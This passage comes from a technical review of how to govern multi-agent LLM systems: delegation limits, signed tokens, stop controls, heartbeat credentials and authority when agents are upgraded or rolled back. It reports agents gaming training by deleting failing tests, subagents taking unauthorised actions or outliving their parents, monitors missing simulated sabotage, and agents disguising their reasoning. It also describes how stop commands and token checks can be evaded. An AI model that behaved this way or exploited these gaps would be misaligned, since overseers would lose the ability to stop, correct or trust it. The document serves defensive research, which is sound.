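Li and colleagues tested part of the design on recorded runs from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). That benchmark gives agents office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, along with a store of sensitive data. A typical store has 29 fields, of which the task needs only three. Any other field that appears in an agent's output, messages or shared memory counts as a leak, even if it never leaves the system.

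Li and colleagues applied a reduced version, CSG Lite, to 4,979 recorded traces. It checked each output, message and memory entry against a disclosure policy, removed forbidden content and logged the decision. The table gives the percentage of traces with a leak.

| Condition | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
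| Output-only filter | 2.9 | 68.8 | 46.7 | 68.8 |
| CSG Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

The output filter cleaned most final answers but barely changed total exposure, because nearly every trace with a leak also had one in the messages between agents. How serious this is depends on what counts as a leak, and the benchmark's definition is strict. A scheduling agent that sends a patient's full record to a colleague's agent has leaked data by this measure, even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe leakage as a proxy for potential harm.

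This test replayed recorded agent runs to study privacy leakage, and did not cover delegation or shutdown. The agents had already finished, so they could not respond to missing information by asking for it again, finding another route or failing the task. The 5.7 per cent figure therefore shows how much a check could have caught in those recordings, but not how a live system would behave.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) also warns that if a policy uses the same labels that grade the results, a perfect test score shows that the system enforces the policy, not that it can identify unsafe actions for itself. The same caution applies to any replay whose disclosure policy draws on the benchmark's lists of permitted fields.

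### Training within the rules

Blocking harmful actions doesn't teach an agent to do useful ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If breaking a rule only costs points, an agent that deletes the failing test and reports success may still come out ahead. Li and colleagues propose "constraint-native" reinforcement learning, which uses the governance log to separate admissible attempts from inadmissible ones before comparing their usefulness. An attempt τ receives the training signal

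A(τ) = (U(τ) − μ) / (σ + δ) if it is admissible, and

A(τ) = −λ Σⱼ max(0, εⱼ − mⱼ(τ)) if it is not.

U is the attempt's usefulness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of U among admissible attempts, and δ is a small constant. The scores mⱼ measure how well the attempt preserved freshness, scope, information flow and auditability, εⱼ is the minimum for each, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

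Suppose two admissible attempts score 80 and 60, and a third scores 95 by deleting the test. The first two receive signals of about +1 and −1, and the third gets no credit for its 95 points. But if the penalty weight λ is 1 and the third attempt misses one minimum by 0.1, its signal is only −0.1. Training would then discourage the rule-breaking attempt less than the admissible one that scored 60. The method therefore still depends on choosing a penalty large enough to prevent this.

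Li and colleagues have not trained a model this way. As a feasibility check, they searched for the best redaction policy on the recorded traces. The policy had to keep forbidden exposure at or below 2 per cent and produce a valid log. Its utility was the share of permitted information kept in the final output, minus penalties for redaction. The search evidently counts exposure differently from the replay, since the output-only filter's exposure is much lower in the search.

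| Policy | Forbidden exposure (%) | Permitted information kept (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 32.8 | 78.7 | 0.718 |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | −0.392 |
| Field-aware | 1.7 | 100 | 0.922 |
| Lenient between agents | 1.7 | 100 | 0.967 |
| Balanced | 1.7 | 100 | 0.980 |

The strict policy was completely safe but useless, because it removed everything the final answers were allowed to contain. The three best policies leaked the same small amount and kept all the permitted information, differing only in how much else they redacted. Their success depends on knowing which fields a task needs. Two experts judged this for every field in AgentLeak, but few software teams could do the same for every task.

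### Vague, conflicting and rigid rules

Many instructions don't translate neatly into predicates. Li and colleagues give the example "Be careful with this data." They argue that a rule needs a checkable form only if it decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and that people can judge the rest.

A survey by Zheng and colleagues suggests that this covers more rules than one might expect, but that translating them takes work. They examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Only 17 per cent concerned matters, such as reasoning or style, that can't be observed in system events. But only 26 per cent of the rest specified everything a program would need to check them. "Run the test suite", for example, doesn't specify the command. A language model translated all 607 rules that the kernel could enforce into code that compiled, but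 code can compile and still express the wrong rule. In the test on 190 traces, overly broad translations caused 17 of the 18 false alarms.

Rules can also conflict. An audit may require records that a privacy rule would delete, and an emergency repair may require skipping a test. Li and colleagues argue that CSG at least makes the choice explicit, because the state shows which rule takes priority and which conflicts need a person's decision. This prevents the agent from settling a conflict unnoticed, but someone still has to rank the rules sensibly in advance or be available when an unforeseen conflict arises.

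Li and colleagues would check only critical actions to avoid slowing everything down. Checks can still substantially disrupt harmless work. In one simulation in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless episode and 2.4 per episode containing an attack.

Checks can also help agents complete more tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four simple checks on an airline-booking benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including forbidden ones. Task success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repetition found almost the same gain. Blocking a forbidden cancellation kept the booking data correct and gave the agent a chance to try something else. Nearly all the gain came from one check, which was right all 161 times it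 refused an action, while another was right only 5 per cent of the time.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found no such benefit in 2,160 episodes of airline and retail customer service. Agents made forbidden changes to the database in 11.1 per cent of episodes without checks, and adding checks did not reduce this significantly. Im traced some failures to the evidence the checks received. Reddy and colleagues' checks read the database directly, whereas Im's used a language model that read a record of the conversation containing only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status began at character 950, so the model rejected a valid request. Moving a rule outside the agent's context doesn't help much if the model checking it works from an incomplete record.

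*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites Li and colleagues' work, is the closest test of CSG's central idea. It tested groups of live agents on 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions, such as sending a letter, for later approval. In one version, a separate agent derived a policy from the user's original request and stored it where the working agents could not change it. A monitor then checked every tool call against that policy. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations, though it didn't eliminate them, and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall.

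In the other version, each agent passed the policy to the next and could narrow but not widen it. This eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls agents attempted for required work, because delegating agents couldn't foresee what later steps would need. The tasks were synthetic and involved no attackers, and the monitor automatically approved every action that needed a user's confirmation.

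CSG combines both approaches. It keeps the rules in a central state, which these results support, but also requires each agent to have a capability derived from its parent's authority. If a delegating agent grants too little authority, the program will block legitimate work even when the central rules allow it.

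## Delegating to subagents without losing the power to stop them

When the coding agent hands the test-tidying to a subagent, it passes on a task, such as "list the duplicate tests", and the authority to carry it out, through access such as a login or a key. The authority may not match the task. If the subagent runs under the coding agent's own login, it can delete every file the coding agent can, even though its task was only to make a list.

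*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the files, accounts and tools it can use. It favors relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce a read-only folder, whereas a phrase like "sensitive data" needs interpretation. Under its proposal, the user describes the limits in plain language, a language model translates them into formal rules, and the user corrects the rules before they take effect. A subagent that misunderstands its task can then damage only what it has permission to access. That may still be a lot, because a subagent that needs to edit one test file often gets write access to the whole folder.

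Delegation can also change who gives approval. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that whoever assigns a subtask may not be the person the work is ultimately for. A subagent that inherits the rule "ask before deleting" may therefore ask the coding agent that assigned its task, which may say yes. A rule that requires approval from a named person avoids this problem.

### Narrowing authority at each step

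Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may be narrowed but never widened. If A(x) is the set of actions that x has authority to take, every parent and child must satisfy

A(child) ⊆ A(parent).

If this holds at every step, no descendant has authority that the first agent lacked.

Suppose the coding agent can read a server's live settings but not edit them, and it asks a subagent to check them for a wrong value. The harness starts the subagent under a standard service account that can also edit settings. The subagent finds the wrong value and corrects it, though nobody authorised the edit. Attenuation would have prevented this by limiting the subagent to permissions its parent had.

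The rule would not have helped if the coding agent could edit the settings itself and had passed on its whole login, because attenuation allows a child's authority to equal its parent's. Someone still has to choose a narrower grant, and one that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

A subagent with suitably narrow authority can still cause harm by asking a more powerful program to act for it. This is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. A user without access to the directory told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked the compiler's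 permission but not the user's.

In the same way, a read-only subagent might report that forty test files are duplicates and should be deleted, and the coding agent might delete them under its own login, even though the subagent's permissions never changed. One remedy is for each request to carry the permissions of whoever made it, so that the file system would block the deletion because the subagent has read-only access. But this is hard when the request is a sentence in a report, because the coding agent may adopt the suggestion as its own plan. A check on the deletion itself works regardless of who suggested it.

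### Signed records of who delegated what

To enforce attenuation, a service must be able to trace an agent's authority to its source. South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let a person sign in to one service with an account from another or give an app access to a calendar. Their design uses three signed pieces of data, called tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It can also include an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

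Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, extends the record across several handoffs. In this protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol, a token is a chain of signed blocks, and every agent that delegates adds a block. Prakash gives an example in which a person asks for research on a topic:

1. The person's system signs the first block. It permits searching and email, spending of up to 500 cents and at most three delegations, and it expires after 30 minutes.
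2. An orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, adds a block for a research agent. This block permits only searching and up to 100 cents, and it must include a reason for the delegation.
3. The research agent attaches the whole chain to its search request.
4. The search server verifies every signature, checks the request against every block, and returns the results.

If the research agent tried to send an email with this token, the mail server would refuse, even though the person's original grant included email.

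In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 100 attempts to widen a grant and all 600 attacks of six kinds. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, but not excessive delegation or delegation without a stated reason. Prakash chose attacks that the protocol was designed to stop, so the results mainly show that the code works as intended. The protocol also works only if the server checks the token. Prakash cites a scan that found no authentication requirement on any of about 2,000 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

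Attenuation limits each descendant separately, but not all of them together. Prakash's spending limits apply to each token, and the servers keep no running total. An orchestrator with a limit of 500 cents could give ten research agents 100 cents each. Every token would be valid, but the agents could spend 1,000 cents between them. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which a parent lends part of its budget to each child and can't lend more than it has left. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes one that reserves money against an overall limit before each transaction.

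Signed delegation also does little to stop an agent quickly. Prakash prefers tokens that expire within an hour over a system for revoking them. If the team stops the orchestrator five minutes after the person's system issued the 30-minute token, the research agent can keep using it for another 25 minutes.

### Why stopping the parent need not stop its children

Like the background clean-up script, a subagent can keep running after its parent stops. It may be on another machine, and the parent may have held the only record of where. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also separates an agent's authority to act for someone from the power to shut the agent down, which may belong to someone else. For example, if the subagent runs on a vendor's service, the team can revoke its access to the team's files, but only the vendor can end the process.

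Many systems have a cancel command, but it usually only asks the receiving program to stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several agent frameworks and protocols. Under MCP, the receiver may ignore a cancellation. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel a task. It has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has no cancel command. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) notes that a parent can also stop waiting for a reply while the child keeps working.

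An experiment in *Nexus* (2026) shows that whether a cancelled job stops can depend on the program receiving the cancellation. In 24 runs, the researchers cancelled a twelve-step job after the third step. Programs that checked for a cancellation before each step stopped at once. The others completed all twelve steps, eight or nine of them after the system had responded to the cancellation.

In the preprint *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. The main tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depended only on the frameworks. Each program recorded when an action took effect, and Khan compared that time with when the framework had paused, cancelled or timed out the run.

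| Control | What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Nothing more happens | In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread still took effect. In the JavaScript one, even code without a separate thread did. |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | Actions took effect after the reported time-out in three frameworks. A fourth made the caller wait past the deadline and completed the action anyway. |
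| Approval pause | Nothing happens until a person decides | In all five frameworks that have such a pause, an action running in parallel took effect during it. |
| Resuming after approval | Each action happens once | Both versions of one framework, LangGraph, repeated an action they had completed before the pause. |

These failures are avoidable. OpenAI's framework, for example, refuses to set a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

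Khan ranks the cancellation failure as less serious than the approval failure because it affects only the action in progress. That is reasonable when the action is sending an email, but a single call to a subagent could include hours of work.

Khan then tested the approval pause with live models. Four models each made 300 runs on three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the pause, so a person who then clicked "reject" would have been too late. The rate was 44 per cent for GPT-4o, 19 per cent for Llama 3.3, 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for DeepSeek. When every action had to pass through a gate outside the framework, none of the 1,200 runs failed this way.

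These rates don't describe ordinary use. Khan chose tasks that tended to trigger the failure, which occurs only when a model requests several actions at once. The test program also placed the consequential action on a branch beside the approval request, so the pause never covered it. In the main experiment, the failure was triggered when a model requested a harmless look-up together with an action that needed approval. That combination never appeared in a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, where 71 batches of calls contained an action that needed approval. On tasks with two independent consequential steps, though, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

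Khan found 13 incidents in public bug reports, which give some evidence from outside the laboratory. In two of them, cancelled work continued. None described an action that took effect while a person was deciding whether to approve it, but a user might not notice if this happened.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists three things a stop command should guarantee: no new tool or model request starts, the harness withdraws any open requests for approval, and helper agents stop and report who stopped them. The researchers tested all three on their own harness, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and they couldn't find the cause. They had not yet ensured that the model later receives a true account of what happened. In one fault, a stop that closed an approval request reached the model as a refusal with an instruction not to retry, although whoever issued the stop might have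 wanted only to pause the work.

### Credentials that lapse when the parent stops

A stop command has to reach every subagent. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes making each subagent depend on a regular signal from its parent instead:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current ten-second interval.
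2. A subagent attaches the latest heartbeat to every request it makes to a service, such as a code repository.
3. The service checks the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. It accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old.
4. If someone stops the parent, the heartbeats end. The last one soon becomes too old, and the service refuses the subagent's requests.

The subagent can't forge a heartbeat because it doesn't have the parent's key. The service doesn't need to contact a central authority, so the method works even if the network between them fails.

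The longest time that a child can go on using its credential after its parent stops is

W = W_max + Δh + ε,

where W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest clock error. The interval counts because the service measures age in whole intervals. It accepts a heartbeat from interval 0 through interval 3 and refuses it from second 40. If the parent stops just after second 0, the child has nearly 40 seconds left. If it stops just before second 10, the child has about 30. Deochake measured a maximum of 39.2 seconds. A service whose clock runs 20 seconds slow could extend the limit to 60.

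The table gives the limit for other intervals, with accurate clocks and a maximum age of three intervals.

| Interval between heartbeats | Longest time a child can outlive its parent | Heartbeat traffic for 1,000 subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 82 KB per second |
| 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 16.4 KB per second |
| 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 5.5 KB per second |

In a test with live models, Deochake killed an orchestrator while its five workers were making tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before the observation ended, and could have continued for nearly an hour. With heartbeats and a limit of 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. In another test, with 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent locked out the other 48 within 16 seconds.

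The workers made about four calls a second in both conditions. At that rate, Deochake's recommended 40-second limit would allow about 160 calls, more than enough to delete a folder of tests. Heartbeats therefore limit how long damage can continue, but the most dangerous actions still need a separate check.

This design can cause false stops, because a service can't distinguish a stopped parent from a lost message. With the recommended settings, a network failure that blocks heartbeats for 40 seconds locks out every subagent, even though the parent is still running. A false stop can also do harm, for instance if a subagent is halfway through moving a directory.

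Deochake simulated scattered heartbeat losses for 100 subagents. Services wrongly refused 0.01 per cent of requests when 1 per cent of heartbeats were lost, 0.15 per cent at 10 per cent loss and 1.24 per cent at 30 per cent loss. Reducing the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 makes stops faster, but at 10 per cent loss it raised the share of requests wrongly refused from 0.15 to 1.11 per cent.

Deochake explains the 0.15 per cent by noting that a subagent must miss four heartbeats in a row, but the probability of that is only 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent. Most of the remaining refusals probably came from subagents that had not yet received their first heartbeat, because refusals also occurred at 1 per cent loss, where no subagent missed two in a row. If so, the simulation overstates the risk from scattered losses once the agents are running. The simulation doesn't cover a failure that cuts off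 all the agents at once, which seems the greater danger.

At 10 per cent loss, sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced false stops to 0.01 per cent. Sending heartbeats in advance had the same effect, but it lets subagents keep running on stored heartbeats after the parent has stopped, unless the operator also changes the parent's key.

The right tolerance for missed heartbeats depends on what they trigger. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), which uses heartbeats only to report whether an agent is running, marks the agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one, so two consecutive losses are enough. If 10 per cent of heartbeats are lost, the chance of losing a given pair is about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 for four in a row. A false alarm does little harm in that protocol, because the agent keeps its authority and its next message corrects the record.

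Heartbeat credentials also do nothing until someone notices a problem and stops the parent, and anyone who steals the parent's key can forge heartbeats. They affect only actions that need the credential. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that any tokens or lasting jobs a subagent has already created with its credential can continue after the credential lapses, as can effects still pending at the time. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a lineage cut, which would disqualify every descendant whose authority depends on the revoked ancestor, including any that were offline at the time.

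### Shutdown procedures after the Hugging Face incident

According to the research organisation METR, hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's systems. Stopping them one at a time would have been slow. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, describes how OpenAI has since changed its response to alarms about dangerous agent activity. Under the new procedure, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

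Like heartbeat credentials, this procedure makes stopping the default, so the responders don't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they pause it. But 30 minutes is enough time for about 7,200 tool calls at the rate of Deochake's five workers. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the delay but also the person who might recognise a false alarm.

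OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's judgement in hindsight, and it doesn't show how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can also miss an agent that disguises its reasoning, as models sometimes tried to do in Hudson's experiment.

Anthropic's published results show how much a monitor can miss. According to Axios, the company has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. In ten trials on each of 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. These figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The 20 attacks that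 the monitor always missed would not have triggered an automatic shutdown that depended on it.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking credentials can't stop a script that doesn't need any. Operators also need to know which subagents a dangerous agent has started to choose the right scope. Otherwise, they can stop only that agent, which may leave its subagents running, or halt the whole account, which stops every other agent the customer uses.

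## Replacing, copying and rolling back agents

When the software team upgrades its coding agent, the team wants the old version to stop and the new one to continue its work. Heartbeat credentials don't help, because they lock out whatever depends on an agent once that agent stops. The new version needs authority of its own, so someone has to decide how much it gets and when the old version loses its authority. The same decisions arise if the team keeps two improved versions, or goes back to last month's version because the new one is worse.

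Zhu and Wang call this problem authorization succession, and their protocol covers all three cases. Their paper is a preprint. They ran the tests themselves, and both work at Accentrust, a company in this business.

### Identical files, different authority

Suppose the team revokes the coding agent's authority on Tuesday because it sent source code to a customer. On Wednesday a colleague who hasn't heard restores the agent from a backup. If the code repository identifies agents by a fingerprint of their files, it will accept the restored agent despite the revocation.

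Zhu and Wang therefore separate an agent's files from its authorised lifetime, which they call a generation. A ledger outside the agent's control gives each generation an identifier:

identifier = H(population, original grant, parent, ancestors, serial number, H(manifest)).

H is a hash function, as in the signed rules of Constraint State Governance, and a population is the group of agents that the ledger governs together. The manifest lists eight items, including the code, the choice of model, the skills and the enforcement settings. The ledger never reuses a serial number, so the agent restored on Wednesday has the same manifest as Monday's but a different identifier. The restored agent is a new generation and has no authority until someone grants it.

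The manifest includes the agent's policy for handling memory but not the notes the agent has stored. A generation can therefore keep its identifier while its notes change, even if the change removes the rule about asking before deleting.

### Two successors and one budget

In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent may spend up to 100 units on payments and run as a single production process. It produces two improved versions. A reviewer checks them separately, finds both changes harmless, and lets each version inherit the original agent's permissions. Together they can now spend 200 units and run as two processes.

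Attenuation doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't cap the combined spending of Prakash's research agents. If every version split in two and passed on its full grant, five rounds would produce 32 agents with 3,200 units between them. The limit has to apply to the sum. If the predecessor was granted b units and has spent d, its successors' budgets must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ b − d.

Permissions can combine in a similar way. Suppose one successor may read customer records and the other may send data outside the company. Neither can leak a record alone, but the first could pass one to the second. Zhu and Wang propose requiring a single generation to hold permission for the complete action, including the purpose and origin of the data. This works only if the program checking the action can detect that the outgoing data came from a customer record.

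Some current coding tools copy authority when they start subagents. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, compiled 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and worked out who could bring each one about in 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. An agent scored 1 for an outcome it could achieve alone and ½ for one that also needed a second participant, such as a person who approves it. When Codex was set to ask for approval, its main agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, for an average score of

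(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

Its subagents also scored 0.764. With full access, both parent and subagents scored 1. Narrower grants are possible. In Gemini CLI's default mode, the investigator subagent scored 0.115, compared with 0.527 for the main agent. These scores cover kinds of action, not amounts of money, and apply to subagents that run alongside their parent. They show that a new agent often receives a copy of existing authority, but they don't measure how often this causes harm.

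### Stale, overlapping and self-approved versions

Revocation can miss a descendant that is offline. Suppose the team revokes the original agent while one of its descendants is on a switched-off laptop. A week later the descendant starts up and presents its stored credential. A service that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept it.

An upgrade can also leave two versions active. If the team activates the new version first and the system crashes before the old one is disabled, both can act with full authority. Disabling the old version first avoids the overlap, but a crash between the two steps then leaves the team without an agent.

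Restoring an earlier version of an agent can bring back authority that the agent has already used. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a manager who approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and an employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent holds the token again and has no memory of using it, so the employee can direct it to delete a different customer's data. In the paper's test, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature, and the attempts failed when the service kept a record of used tokens. Two attempts are few, but a service without such a record cannot recognise a used token. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) uses a machine-checked model to define what saving and resuming an agent should guarantee, measures five frameworks against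 it, and supplies a repair for the component that stores saved states.

An agent may also arrange approval for its own replacement. If the coding agent submits its replacement with approvals from three review agents it launched itself, the team sees three names, although all the approvals come from one party.

### From quarantine to activation

Zhu and Wang's protocol replaces one version with another in five steps:

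1. **Quarantine.** The new version runs in isolation, where people and programs can test it. It has no authority to take protected actions, such as payments or deletions, however well it performs.
2. **Independent evidence.** An evaluator approves this exact generation and manifest. A fixed register records who controls each evaluator and each proposer, and the ledger rejects the approval if both have the same controller.
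3. **Reservation.** The ledger works out how much authority the old version has left and reserves the new version's share. In the prototype, the old version can take no new protected actions while the reservation lasts.
4. **Switch.** In a single transaction, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one. After a crash, the ledger returns to the state before the switch or the state after it.
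5. **Checks on each action.** A gateway through which every protected action must pass consults the ledger. It refuses the action unless the generation is active, no ancestor is revoked, the permission covers the action and enough budget remains.

If the old version had 100 units and has spent 25, the new one can receive at most 75. The reservation prevents the old version from spending those 75 units during the switch. It also interrupts the old version's work, and the prototype has no timer that releases an abandoned reservation. An upgrade that stalls at the third step could therefore leave the agent unable to act until someone intervenes.

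When two successors replace one agent, the ledger checks both at once and activates them in the same transaction that retires the original. The successors might receive 40 and 35 of the remaining 75 units. Zhu and Wang's general model lets both hold the same permission if the original grant allowed two holders. The prototype gives each permission to only one successor, so a team couldn't use it to turn one payment agent into two identical ones. The prototype also can't merge two branches and combine their authority.

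### Revoking part of a lineage

To make revocation reach every descendant, the protocol gives each generation g a mark a(g), which all its successors inherit along with the marks of earlier ancestors:

A(g) = A(parent of g) ∪ {a(g)}.

A lineage cut adds one mark to a permanent list. The gateway then refuses any new action by a generation whose set A(g) contains a mark on the list. The descendant on the laptop doesn't need to receive a message, because the gateway will refuse its first protected action after startup. A cut applies from the next check, whereas a heartbeat credential remains usable until the last signal expires. However, the gateway must have the ledger's current state, and it refuses the action if that state is missing.

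Like any revocation, a cut leaves the process running, free to do anything that doesn't pass through the gateway.

Where the team makes the cut determines which agents lose their authority. Suppose the original had two successors, A and B, and C later replaced B. If the fault entered with B, the team can cut B's mark, which disqualifies C but leaves A working. Cutting the original's mark would disqualify all of them. The team makes no cut in an ordinary upgrade, so successors keep their authority after their predecessor retires. But in *L3M*, retiring an agent also retires its descendants, starting with the most distant, which suits subagents whose work should end with their parent's.

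If the team wants to keep using C's files after the cut, somebody outside the lineage has to issue a new grant, supported by independent evidence. Zhu and Wang call this an independent re-root. It can happen only when no agent in the population is active, so A would have to stop too. The new grant comes with a new lifetime budget, but a separate ceiling still limits how much the agents can hold at once. If the old lineage had spent 90 units, a new grant of 100 could bring total spending to 190, though in this case someone has decided to allow the extra spending.

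### Going back to an earlier version

Under the protocol, rollback creates a new generation from old files. The restored version goes through the same steps as an upgrade, with fresh evidence and a new serial number, and takes over only what the current version has left. Suppose the original spent 25 of its 100 units, its successor spent another 30, and the team then returns to the original's files. The restored version can have at most 45 units, and it can't reuse the original's approvals. Rollback doesn't reverse payments already made, because the protocol restores only the software.

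If the team cuts the faulty version before rolling back in an emergency, it will need a re-root instead of an ordinary rollback, because the restored version would descend from the cut one. Rolling back first avoids this, but the faulty version keeps its authority until an evaluator has approved the restored version and the ledger has reserved its share.

### What Zhu and Wang proved and tested

Zhu and Wang prove that, under ten assumptions, the protocol prevents each of the failures above. Past spending plus the budgets of all active descendants never exceeds the original grant, and no descendant can take a new protected action after a cut to its lineage. The old and new versions are never active together. A restored version regains none of its old authority, and a candidate can't activate itself using only approvals it controls.

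Two of the assumptions, complete mediation and the correct extraction of effects, also limited Constraint State Governance. Another is that the ledger has a complete record of parentage that nobody can rewrite. Some assumptions are close to the conclusions. For example, the result about revoked descendants follows in a few lines from the assumption that the gateway checks for cuts at every protected action. The proofs are still useful because they show that the checks are sufficient together, even for descendants many generations away. But most of the difficulty is in building a system that satisfies the assumptions. The prototype doesn't satisfy all of them, because it doesn't verify signatures or authenticate whoever sends it a command.

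The main tests covered four things:

| Test | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 64 of 64 correct | 32 cases, each submitted once as a direct call and once as a message |
| Altered records | 28 of 28 rejected | Records with one important fact changed and the enclosing hashes recomputed |
| Crashes | 16 of 16 recovered | Interruptions at 16 points while the ledger saves a switch |
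| Competing successors | 32 of 32 correct | Different orders in which two candidates try to replace the same agent |

Twenty-four of the 32 cases pair each of six parts of an agent, such as its code or memory policy, with each of four kinds of change: harmless changes, changes that narrow the agent's authority, changes that expand it, and changes that weaken a control. The other eight cover replacement and the failures described above. The ledger should allow 14 of the 32 cases and refuse 18.

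The 64 decisions are 32 decisions made twice, because both routes lead to the same ledger. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that the prototype follows its rules in situations they thought of, but it can't be used to estimate how often the prototype would fail in others. The crash test is narrower but more thorough, since it interrupts a single saving procedure before and after each main step. Twelve interruptions led back to the state before the switch and four to the state after it, and none left both versions active or both inactive. A ledger spread over several computers could fail in ways this test doesn't cover.

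Zhu and Wang also connected the prototype to two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can produce modified versions of themselves. In each, the gateway allowed an action by the successor and refused the same action by its predecessor. But the Darwin Gödel Machine made only one edit, which Zhu and Wang had written, and didn't run its own process of repeated self-improvement.

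Zhu and Wang acknowledge that even a perfect implementation would conserve authority without making a successor aligned. The prototype stores a fingerprint of the evaluator's evidence and the verdict "approve", but doesn't examine the evidence. A successor with 75 units could waste them all on permitted payments and pass every check. It could also ignore an instruction to work on something else.

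### Fresh approval after every change

A stricter policy is to require new approval whenever an agent changes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that contains the identity of the agent's model, its permissions and a fingerprint of its tools. If any of these change, the certificate is invalid until a person or organisation authorises the agent again. For example, an agent approved for writing and testing code would lose access if it installed a web browser from a plugin marketplace.

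In Zhou's basic version, verifying a certificate takes about 97 microseconds, so human approval takes up most of the time. If 20 agents each change their tools five times a day and each approval takes ten minutes, people would spend nearly 17 hours a day on approvals.

To keep approvals manageable, Zhou doesn't require them for changes to memories and preferences, arguing that tools determine which actions are possible, while context only determines which ones the agent chooses. Zhou relies on audit records and replayed runs to check those choices. But a rule like "ask before deleting" often exists only in the context, so it could change without approval and make the agent harder to correct. A closed-source tool could also change unnoticed, because its fingerprint covers only its public description.

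Fresh approval alone doesn't solve the doubled-budget problem either. A reviewer who approves 100 units for one successor on Monday and 100 for another on Tuesday has authorised 200, perhaps without noticing. Zhou's rules keep each child's limits within its parent's but don't add the children's limits together.

Zhu and Wang tested simplified versions of several policies on their 32 cases. A rule that rejects any successor whose files or settings differ at all refused the 18 forbidden changes, but also the 14 acceptable ones. A rule that compares each successor separately with a fixed ceiling got 29 cases right, missing the copied budget and two violations involving inherited authority. Since Zhu and Wang chose the mix of cases, the kinds of error are more informative than the scores.

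### Authority earned below a fixed ceiling

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes a less strict policy called Earned Authority. The person who grants authority sets two limits in advance. The first is a transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change the grant can survive. The second is a ceiling B, the largest set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. Whatever authority the system proposes at time t, the agent receives only the part within the ceiling:

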